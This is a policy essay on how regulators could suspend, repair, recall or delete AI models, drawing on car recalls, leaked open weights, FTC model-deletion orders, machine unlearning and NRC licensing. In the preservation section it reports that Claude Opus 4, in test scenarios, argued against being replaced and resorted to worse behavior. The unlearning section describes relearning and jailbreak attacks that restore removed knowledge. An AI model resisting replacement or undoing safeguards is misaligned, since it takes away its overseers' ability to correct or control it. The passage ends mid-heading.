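The US car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has more experience than anyone in AI with checking software repairs. It treats a safety defect in a car's software as grounds for a full recall even if the manufacturer can fix it by sending new software to the car wirelessly, without the owner having to visit a garage.

The largest test so far is Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. NHTSA had investigated for more than two years and linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers. Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent such misuse. The update added checks on drivers who used automatic steering off major highways or near traffic controls, and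 drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose the feature, according to Teslarati, a news site for Tesla enthusiasts.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla's update had reached 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99%, by the end of 2025.

It is unclear whether the update made the cars safer. On April 25, 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars. It also records Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove much, because no repair prevents every crash and the agency gave no rate for comparison. NHTSA's own test results are more troubling. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot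 faults* (2024) reports that, with the camera covered, the agency's testers found no difference between cars with and without the update in when driver warnings began.

Better warnings might not have been enough. Missy Cummings, who studies how people use automated systems, told Fortune that drivers tend to stop thinking about the road once a car steers itself, and that no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention. If she is right, Tesla was trying to fix with software a problem caused partly by asking people to supervise a car that rarely needed their help. NHTSA doesn't seem to have reached a conclusion. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an independent listing, still showed the inquiry as open in April 2026, two years after it began.

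Waymo's driverless taxis resemble a hosted model more closely, because the company operates the whole fleet and no owner can decline an update. In 2025 some of them drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo said it had repaired the software in every affected car by November 17, and filed a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by then the school district in Austin, Texas, had issued its twentieth citation, for an incident after the repair.

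NHTSA opened a recall query on November 6, 2026, almost a year after the repair. It says most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo finished the repair. A complete repair would have prevented these incidents, but the update may still have helped, since most of the period under investigation also came after it. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Later updates may have completed the repair.

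Some software repairs end without a dispute. NHTSA closed an investigation of power-steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas after an over-the-air recall meant to protect an electronic part from excess voltage. In April 2026 it closed another, into a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, after Tesla improved how the cars detect obstacles. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* notes that the accidents happened at low speed and injured nobody, and that NHTSA expressly declined to say that no defect existed. It is fairly easy to check whether a circuit still fails or a car still hits gates, but harder to measure human attention or a language model's response to every prompt someone might invent.

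### Who should decide that a repair works

Car companies can send out a software repair while NHTSA is still deciding whether it is adequate, and the cars stay on the road. Users of a suspended AI model have to wait until somebody approves the repair, which gives the developer a strong reason to finish quickly and to choose a test that the repaired model can pass.

The developer should do the first round of testing, since it knows the system best, but it shouldn't do the final check. OpenAI's tests before the April release were a sincere attempt to find problems, but they missed the fault that users noticed within days. Whoever found the fault should repeat the original attack, but may also have interests of their own, as Amazon did. The final check is better left to government specialists or an independent laboratory with access to the repaired system.

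This is roughly what happened with Fable, where government testers reportedly rejected Anthropic's first changes. But the Commerce Department never published the test that Fable eventually passed.

A suspension order should therefore state what the developer must show before the model can return to service. Testers should at least repeat the reported attack, but a repair trained on that attack will usually pass, so they also need to try variations that the developer hasn't seen. They should run a large sample of ordinary requests to count how many the filter wrongly blocks, and test whatever system answers the blocked requests, which in Fable's case is Opus 4.8.

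The pass mark can't be zero failures, because probably no model would pass. A more workable mark for hacking, based on Anthropic's proposed scoring scheme, would require that people who get past the safeguards gain little beyond what other available models would give them. That standard would loosen every time a competitor released a more dangerous model. An agency could avoid this by limiting the comparison to named models as they stood on the date of the order.

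Even a good test will miss some faults, and some appear only when millions of people use the model. An agency could restore access in stages, starting with a limited group of users, and require the developer to report any recurrence for some months afterwards. When Anthropic brought Fable back, it voluntarily did part of this by inviting outside researchers to submit new jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The developer should also keep the earlier version loaded during those months in case the repair fails.

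## Models whose weights have already been copied or released

Developers can suspend, roll back or repair a model only if they control the computers that run it, and they lose that control once other people have the weights. Revoking a developer's license stops it from posting or selling the weights or releasing an improved version. This slows the supply of new copies but doesn't remove existing ones. Those copies don't get used up like a withdrawn drug or wear out like an old car, and anyone who has one can duplicate it perfectly, so the number of copies can still grow.

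### An illustration: 100,000 downloads

Suppose people have downloaded an open-weight model 100,000 times from its main host (all figures here are invented). Some downloaded it twice or deleted it, so 60,000 working copies remain. A regulator then revokes the maker's permission to distribute the model, and the host removes the page.

Removing a model's download page sharply reduces new downloads, since most casual users give up. If the page supplied 300 downloads a day and mirrors (copies that other people post elsewhere) now supply 30, the removal has stopped nine downloads in ten. But 30 a day still adds 900 copies in the first month, so a stock of 60,000 rises to 60,900 unless some owners delete theirs.

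Existing copies keep working, even offline. Even if the regulator could contact all 60,000 owners and 95% of them deleted the file, 3,000 copies would remain, and any one of them could be used to start a new mirror.

Other people have also made 2,000 fine-tuned descendants. Some are complete models that contain a slightly changed copy of the original weights and work without the original. Others are adapters, small files that record only the changes and must be loaded on top of the original to work. The host can delete descendants whose makers named the original on their pages, but makers can leave the name out. An order might not cover descendants, although some bills extend to derived models.

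The order works best against companies that host the model commercially. Say a dozen companies run the model on their own chips and sell access to it. Because they have offices and bank accounts, most would stop soon after receiving an order. Their customers could then use the model only by running it themselves, which is hard if it is large. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, far more than the memory of a home computer's graphics card.

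### LLaMA, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek

Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved, but they leaked within days. CyberScoop reported that a link posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board, spread quickly and that the model was easy to download through various torrents. With a torrent, users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central website holds a copy that a court could order removed.

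Meta sent takedown requests to the websites it could identify. On March 20, 2023, it asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove a repository that helped people download LLaMA. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of the first. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta also complained to Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

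The requests made LLaMA harder to find on respectable sites but didn't affect the torrents. Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley told Meta in a U.S. Senate letter of June 6, 2023, that the model would "always be available to bad actors". They also accepted that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and then had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the first.

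Runway, a New York company, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024. Stanford researchers had found that LAION, the image index used to train the model, contained links to sexual images of children. They also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was lightly filtered, as the most popular model for generating explicit images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A researcher at Berkeley had recently asked Runway why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of old models.

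Other users soon replaced it. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers a copy that it describes as exact, with the same hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 reported on Hugging Face's forum that Runway's page was missing, and the reply gave the address of another copy. DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-5* page advertises the model as a paid service. The removal broke software that fetched the model automatically from Runway's address. But the next day, a developer called dn6 explained on Hugging Face that copies saved on a user's own machine should still load and that everyone else could point their software to a different address. Some people presumably gave up looking, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

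When governments acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in early 2025, they targeted its chatbot service, not its weights. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked the company on January 28 how it handled personal data. Xinhua's *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025) reported that the app disappeared from both companies' Italian stores the next day but kept working for people who already had it. Despite that headline, DeepSeek seems to have removed the app itself. According to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, DeepSeek told the regulator it had done so and claimed that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante's statement (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announced an order limiting the processing of Italian users' data. The service was still accessible through its website that day.

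In February, South Korea's privacy commission had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app. Existing users could keep using it, and the app returned to app stores in April after the company changed how it handled data.

Neither Italy nor South Korea tried to remove the weights, and people in both countries could still download them. The countries' privacy concerns gave them little reason to act, because a person who runs DeepSeek's model on their own computer sends no data to the company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists further DeepSeek models with unrestricted open weights from May and December 2025. It tested the December model through Fireworks, an American host.

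### Terminating a private license

Open-weight models usually come with a different kind of license, a private permission from the maker that sets terms for copying and using the file. Meta can terminate its licenses for Llama 2 and later models if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. The license for Stable Diffusion 1.5 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission, so people who posted mirrors were probably within their rights. It also reserves a right to restrict the model remotely if someone misuses it, but the published file has no mechanism for doing so. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT license, which has no termination clause.

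Normally only the maker, or whoever owns the rights, can enforce these terms, and ownership isn't always clear. Stability AI, another company behind Stable Diffusion, once asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's version as leaked property and then withdrew the request, according to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread. To sue, an owner has to identify the user. It can claim breach of contract only against someone who accepted the terms, which people who got LLaMA from a torrent never did. A copyright claim doesn't depend on accepting the terms, but whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled, since an automated process chose the numbers.

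A regulator isn't a party to the private license and can't terminate it. Meta also couldn't end a law-abiding user's license just because Meta had lost its own official permission, since the user wouldn't have broken any terms. A government could require developers to make the loss of that permission a ground for termination in future licenses. Honest companies would then have a clear duty to stop using the model, but the requirement wouldn't help anyone find the companies that kept using it.

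### Stolen weights

A leak gives the weights to everyone, but a thief may want to keep them secret. Publishing a stolen frontier model would lose some of the advantage for someone selling access to it, or for an intelligence service using it. Police could in principle recover the only stolen copy if they found it in time, for instance on a rented server, but almost certainly not if a foreign government had it.

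Revoking a developer's license after its model weights are stolen does not stop the thief from using them. It might make matters worse, because the developer's security staff and customers would lose the model while the thief could still use it to attack them. Theft is already a crime, and US trade-secret law also protects weights that the owner has kept secret, but that protection weakens once the weights are public.

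The most useful measures are those taken before a theft. A developer can encrypt the stored weights, limit which employees can read them, and cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At ten megabytes a second, a one-terabyte model takes more than a day to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic announced transfer limits like these in May 2025. They don't stop distillation, which trains a new model on the original's outputs and doesn't require access to its weights.

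### What a government can still reach

A government can order large hosts to remove a model and cloud providers to stop offering it. Companies increasingly get open models through these hosts and providers. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Reflection, an American developer, launched its open models with more than 40 partners, including Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Banks and hospitals that openly use a banned model would mostly stop, since they have auditors and could face penalties.

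A host can try to block banned models by comparing the hash of each upload with a list, but this is easy to evade because changing a single weight changes the hash. People can also use hashes to find copies of deleted models. After the site Civitai deleted models made to imitate real people, users reposted them on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that a separate website let people enter a deleted model's hash and get a link to the new copy.

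A government can also stop the maker from publishing improvements. Most users eventually want a better model, so they leave one that is no longer improved. This is slow, and it works least well on people who like the old model because of its faults. Comfy-Org's page describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several generations out of date, but people still keep copies available.

Removing open models also takes them away from defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organization, calls this overstated because criminals change tactics in a week and a hospital can't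 adapt that fast. Delangue may be right about a software company with good engineers, and Papadatos about a hospital with old machines. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far.

### How long withholding a closed model delays access

If a government keeps a closed model off the market, other developers continue building models, and some of them publish the weights. The benefit of withholding the closed model therefore depends partly on how soon an open-weight model matches it.

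*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, comparing each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored as high on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow each day until someone releases a better open model. The lag on the day of release is more useful to a regulator, and for Kimi K3.1 Pro it was 64 days. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind when they came out.

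Raschka's dates also allow a rough estimate for Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and Kimi scored higher than any closed model before Fable 5.1, including the original Fable 5. Even a permanent ban on Fable 5 would have delayed public access to a model with its general score by less than five months.

The government's concern in June was hacking, which general scores don't measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

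The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. This is plausible because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. The gap may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months, citing US restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers' improved defenses against distillation. If open models do depend on distillation, withholding a closed model could delay them further, because their developers could no longer train on its answers. The published lags would then understate the delay a ban would cause, because they come from a period when competitors could use the closed models.

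A six-month delay can help if people use it to repair software. But some hacking ability is already public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. The page also cites an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, an order to commercial hosts will also work only for a limited time, since users will eventually be able to run an equally capable model at home.

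### Locks built into hardware

Engineers have proposed two ways to keep control of a model after its weights leave the developer. One is to distribute the weights only in encrypted form. A customer's chip contains a secret key installed at the factory and uses it to prove to the developer's server that it is genuine and running approved software. The server then sends a second key, which decrypts the weights inside protected memory that the customer can't read. If the second key expires every week, the developer can suspend the model by not sending a new one.

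The developer has to do this before the first release, because anyone with an unencrypted copy can ignore the lock. It also removes much of what people want from open weights, such as the freedom to inspect and change the model. The method is better suited to a business that needs to run a powerful model on its own premises than to a public download.

Some of the hardware already exists. Nvidia has sold data-center chips with protected processing since its H100 generation. They offer real protection against an intruder who breaks in over a network, but less against the machine's owner. A customer who wanted to keep a suspended model would have the machine and plenty of time to attack it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory, they extracted the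 secret keys that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine. These keys also let them defeat Nvidia's protection, which relies partly on the server's main processor. On AMD machines, they extracted keys belonging to software running in protected memory.

The other proposal is to restrict the chips that models run on. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND, examines this idea under the name offline licensing. A chip would need a digitally signed permit that covers a limited amount of computing. When the permit ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner installed a new one, which could arrive on a memory stick. A regulator could refuse to renew the permits of a data center that kept running a banned model. But the regulator would first have to discover that the data center was running it, and because a simple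 permit doesn't identify the model, the refusal would also stop everything else on those chips.

Chips need this lock before they are sold, and chips already in use pose the same problem as downloaded weights. A software update might add the lock to some of these chips, but owners who expected it to be used against them would decline the update. However, chips wear out and become obsolete, so a rule for new ones would gradually cover most of the world's computing power.

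The evidence for renewable chip permits is mainly designs, and there seems to be no public trial at the scale of a data center. Nvidia opposes the idea, and argued in August 2025 that a kill switch in its chips would be a gift to hackers. That is a fair objection to any system where one stolen signing key could disable or unlock millions of chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on where exported chips are, but not permits to run them. No government appears to have made either lock a condition of releasing a model.

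## Orders to delete a trained model

A government can order a developer to destroy a model while the developer still controls every copy. US authorities have obtained several such orders since 2019, because the companies had obtained data unlawfully or, in one case, used face recognition carelessly. None of these orders came from fear of what a model could do, which was officials' concern with Fable 5.

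### The FTC's remedy

If a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, an order to delete only the data lets it keep the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has therefore sometimes made companies destroy the model as well. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making a wrongdoer give up its profits.

The remedy first appeared in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected Facebook users' data through a quiz app. The FTC found that the company had deceived consumers. The *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the data and any work product derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against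 Cambridge Analytica*, so nobody argued against the remedy.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC accused it of misleading users about this and about deleting the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under the 2021 settlement, set out in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a commissioner who welcomed this as a "course correction", because the FTC had previously let violators keep technology built on "ill-gotten data".

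WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered children a diet program called Kurbo. US law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data online, and the FTC alleged that WW hadn't done this properly. To settle the complaint, WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models built with the data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) noted that algorithms weren't the main issue in the case and suggested that destroying them might become a standard penalty. The FTC obtained similar terms from the camera company Ring and the education company Edmodo, according to Locke Lord (2024).

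The Rite Aid case is the most relevant to dangerous models. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain had used face recognition in its stores without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. Because the complaint concerned how Rite Aid used the system, and not only where its data came from, the law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* treats "use-based" deletion as a separate type. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) also barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

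In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC (2025), also ordered Alipay to destroy a scoring model. Kakao Pay, a payments company, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without proper consent. Alipay used the data to score whether each customer would have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store, although fewer than a fifth of Kakao Pay account holders used Apple devices.

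| Case | Legal basis | What the company had to destroy | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deception, under the FTC Act | Facebook data and any work product derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement, and a list of everyone who had received the data |
| Everalbum (2021) | Deception, under the FTC Act | Photos from closed accounts, face data made without consent, and models | 30 days for the photos, 90 for the rest | Sworn statements, listing anything the company had to keep |
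| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Children's data collected without proper consent, and models built with it | 90 days for the models | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Unfairness, under the FTC Act | Customers' photos and videos, and any data or models derived from them | 45 days, and 60 to tell outside recipients to do the same | Sworn statement, and any replies from recipients |
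| Alipay (2025) | Personal Information Protection Act | The scoring model | None announced | None announced |

The FTC relies heavily on the sworn statements. The Everalbum order also lets its staff demand records, interview employees and pose as customers, but these powers are better for discovering that a company is still selling a model than for finding a copy on a forgotten disk. The FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's compliance report at the request of the World Privacy Forum. The company, now called Paravision, covers the deletion in one sentence of that report, saying that it submitted its statements on time.

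Paravision still sells face recognition. It says it trained the current product on public datasets, images of consenting employees and pictures bought from suppliers who must obtain consent. If so, the order worked as intended, because the company lost what it had gained from Ever's users but could start again with lawful data.

The FTC has since become less keen on the remedy. In 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Hogan Lovells interpreted this as a new approach to AI enforcement in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. In 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though all options remained open, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. In June 2026 the agency ordered an education company to delete unnecessary data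 after a breach affecting more than 10 million students, but the Mealey's report *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) mentions no models. The FTC seems to have issued no new order to destroy an AI model since the change of administration in January 2025.

Courts have barely tested orders to delete a model. Cambridge Analytica didn't contest its order, and the other American companies agreed to theirs. Kakao Pay sued over its sanctions and lost in 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that the company was considering an appeal. But that case was about sharing data, not destroying Alipay's model. A frontier developer with a model worth billions of dollars would probably challenge such an order in court.

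### Why a general model is harder to delete

A large general model is stored in many more places than Alipay's, which did one job for one company. The developer loads copies onto thousands of chips, saves intermediate versions during training, and makes automatic backups. Its cloud partners have their own copies and backups. If a company's backups are encrypted, it can make them unusable by destroying the only key, but this helps only if nobody has already made an unencrypted copy.

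Deleting the original model also leaves fine-tuned versions of it in place. An order worded like Everalbum's would arguably cover them, since their makers developed them partly with the same data, but it might not bind the people who have them. Rite Aid had to find the outside firms that had received its data or models, tell them to delete everything and demand written confirmation, but it had no power to make them comply.

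Models distilled from the original's answers are a harder problem because they contain none of its weights. Cambridge Analytica had to delete any information that originated even partly from the Facebook data. Applied literally to a chatbot, that wording could cover every later model trained on its answers and every business letter it had helped write, so an agency would need to set a narrower limit. If the complaint is about stolen data, the agency could reasonably limit the order to models that contain the original weights. For a dangerous ability, it makes more sense to test each descendant for that ability, wherever its weights came from.

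The phrase "in whole or in part" would also expose nearly every large model to destruction, because these models are trained on much of the public internet, and some of that data is almost certainly unlawful. Developers will offer to remove the influence of the unlawful data instead.

### Machine unlearning

The sure way to remove some data's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which is very expensive for a frontier model. Machine unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the trained model's weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the aim as removing the influence of chosen "forget data" while preserving performance on everything else. A simple method reverses the usual training step, changing the weights to make the answer to be forgotten less likely. It usually also includes some ordinary training on other material so that the model keeps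 its general skills.

Often, a model that is supposed to have forgotten information has only stopped giving it in the usual circumstances. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* cites studies that recovered such information by rephrasing the question, translating it into another language or adding a jailbreak prompt.

A tougher test is a relearning attack, in which researchers briefly retrain the model on the forgotten material. Any model can learn this material, so the warning sign is that the model relearns it much faster than one that never saw it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with several older methods relearned the material quickly. The paper's own method resisted better but still fell short of full retraining.

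*BLADE* (August 2026) shows that a good first result can be misleading. The researchers used a standard test in which a small language model has to forget facts about invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the material, their method scored 0.97 out of 1 for making it forget while preserving its other knowledge and fluency, against 0.83 for the next best method. Both methods did worse after the researchers retrained the models with a single pass through the forgotten facts.

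*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation of why removed knowledge can return when a model is trained further. A model represents a piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, and most of the variation in those numbers lies along a few main directions. Existing unlearning methods mainly change these directions, and further training easily changes them back. The paper's method changes the minor directions instead, and much less knowledge returned in tests on hazardous biology and hacking. The result is promising, but attackers have had little time to look for a way around the method.

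How much it matters that unlearning can be reversed depends on the purpose of the order. The usual relearning attack requires the forgotten data, and someone who already has a child's records gains little by teaching them to a model. If the order targets dangerous skills, the attacker wants abilities that go well beyond the training examples, and public textbooks might be enough to restore them. A developer can refuse to let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but it can't stop a thief from fine-tuning stolen weights. Hacking skills are also hard to isolate for unlearning, because engineers need much of the same knowledge to repair software. On present evidence, unlearning is a useful extra safeguard for a hosted model but a poor substitute for deletion.

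### The case for deleting a dangerous model

The argument for destroying a model because of what it can do has four premises:

1. The model can cause grave harm, and nobody can reliably prevent this with filters or repairs.
2. Suspending the model isn't enough, because a thief, a disloyal employee, a new owner or a later government could put the stored weights back into use.
3. Destroying the copies within reach would remove most of that danger.
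4. The danger removed is greater than the value of anything lost with the model.

If all four are true, an authority should order deletion. The point about stored weights is the strongest. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would be worth stealing for as long as it existed, and its owner would have to guard it perfectly for years, whereas deleting it would end the risk of theft at once.

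The premise about copies fails if strangers or a foreign intelligence service already have the weights.

Officials can also be wrong about the danger, or about whether a repair is possible. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. If it had ordered deletion within ten days, Anthropic would have had to train the model again to restore it, and might have claimed compensation. Rite Aid's 45-day deadline or Everalbum's 90-day deadline would have left officials time to change their minds. An emergency is a good reason to stop a model within hours, but once the model has stopped and its weights are secure, deleting it is rarely as urgent.

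Deleting a model also destroys evidence. Investigators may need to run the model to find out what went wrong, injured people may need it to prove their case in court, and the developer may need it to show that the accusation was false. The FTC's orders already include some exceptions. Cambridge Analytica didn't have to delete anything that a government agency had asked it to keep, and Everalbum could keep material that court rules required as evidence.

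Even after deleting a model completely, the developer still has its training data, its code and engineers who have built the model before. LexBlog argued after the Everalbum case that large companies could rebuild a deleted model in days or weeks. Rebuilding a frontier model would more realistically take months and cost perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. If the problem was the data, the developer can acceptably rebuild the model with lawful data. But if the model was deleted because of a dangerous ability, the new one will probably be just as dangerous, so the government would also have to forbid the developer from training it.

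### Preservation and sealed custody

Recent proposals and promises favor keeping a model's weights rather than deleting them. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill that Representative Ted Lieu drafted in July 2026, would require a company that received an emergency shutdown order to "preserve the model weights and telemetry" (the records of how the system ran). The government would then use an audit, inspection or forensic review to check that the company had obeyed, rather than rely on a sworn statement alone.

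On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to study old models and perhaps offer them again, since some users prefer them. It also gives a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and resorted to worse behavior when the testers left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that a model will have less reason to resist if it expects its weights to be kept. Its most speculative reason is that models might have interests. The pledge makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous, but a voluntary promise wouldn't excuse the company from obeying a deletion order.

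Sealed custody would be a middle course. The developer and its cloud partners would destroy every copy but one, encrypt that one, and store it on a machine with no network connection. They could divide the key among the developer, a court and an independent laboratory, so that unlocking the weights would require any two of the three. The court would approve access for a stated purpose, such as reproducing a fault or testing a repair, and the laboratory would run the model and record what it did.

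Keeping one sealed copy of the model and deleting the rest protects against a mistaken finding and preserves the evidence, which full deletion does not. It also leaves far fewer copies to steal than an ordinary suspension does. It doesn't prevent retraining, and someone still has to verify that the other copies are gone, which is just as hard as in a full deletion. The sealed copy would also tempt governments. An intelligence agency might want to use a model that its own government had declared too dangerous for everyone else, which is a good reason to keep at least one part of the key outside government.

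Custody also needs an end date, because otherwise the weights may be kept long after people have forgotten why they are dangerous. Everalbum had to delete any material it had kept as evidence within 30 days after its duty to preserve it ended. A custody order could similarly require the weights to be destroyed once the appeals and lawsuits are over, unless a court finds a reason to keep the model or return it.

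## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspends and revokes licenses

When Senator Graham asked about licensing AI in 2023, his example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States. The NRC has detailed rules for taking a license back, but it has shut reactors only occasionally and has almost always suspended operation instead of revoking the license.

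### The order and the answer

The procedure is in section 2.202 ("Orders") of the NRC's regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. To modify, suspend or revoke a license, the NRC serves the holder with an order that states what it proposes to do and why. The reason can be a violation or a "potentially hazardous condition" for which nobody is to blame. The holder normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and may demand a hearing. Anyone else the order might harm can also request one. A holder who consents to the order gives up the right to a hearing and to challenge the order in court.

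The hearing usually comes before an order takes effect, but the NRC can make an order effective at once if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was willful. It must give its reasons. The license holder can then ask the official presiding over the case to set aside the immediate effect, on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence. The holder must produce some evidence for this, and NRC staff have five days to respond. The staff must then persuade the official that they had adequate evidence and that the matter was urgent.

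These rules favor keeping the reactor shut. The presiding officer can't pause the order while considering the challenge. Even if the holder wins, the order stays in force until the NRC's commissioners have reviewed the decision. But the rules now require a prompt hearing, which earlier versions did not, as the NRC acknowledged when proposing the change.

Anthropic got much less in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's letter took effect immediately without giving a basis for the restriction.

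### Grounds for revocation

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, allows the NRC to revoke a license on any of these grounds:

- The applicant made a material false statement.
- The NRC has learned of conditions that would have justified refusing the license in the first place.
- The holder failed to build or operate the plant as the license required.
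- The holder violated the act or an NRC regulation.

The ground about newly discovered conditions would be the most useful for AI, because people often discover what a model can do only after its release. It lets the NRC act even against a license holder who was honest and careful. But it depends on a standard for granting licenses. Without a rule on which abilities disqualify a model, nobody can tell whether a new discovery would have justified refusing the license.

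### Reactors the NRC has shut

| Reactor | Date of order | Reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | March 13, 1979 | Faulty earthquake calculations | NRC ended the order on May 24, after 72 days |
| FitzPatrick | March 13, 1979 | The same | August 14, after 154 days |
| Surry 1 | March 13, 1979 | The same | August 22, after 162 days |
| Beaver Valley 1 | March 13, 1979 | The same | August 1979 |
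| Three Mile Island 1 | July 2, 1979 | Doubts about safety after the accident at Unit 2 | NRC lifted the order on May 29, 1985, but a court blocked the restart until October |
| Peach Bottom 2 and 3 | March 31, 1987 | Operators slept on duty | NRC allowed a restart two years later |
| Davis-Besse | None issued | Suspected cracks | Owner shut the reactor in February 2002, and NRC approved a restart in March 2004 |

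The fifth reactor in the March 1979 group, Surry 2, was already out of service for repairs and stayed that way.

#### An error in a computer program

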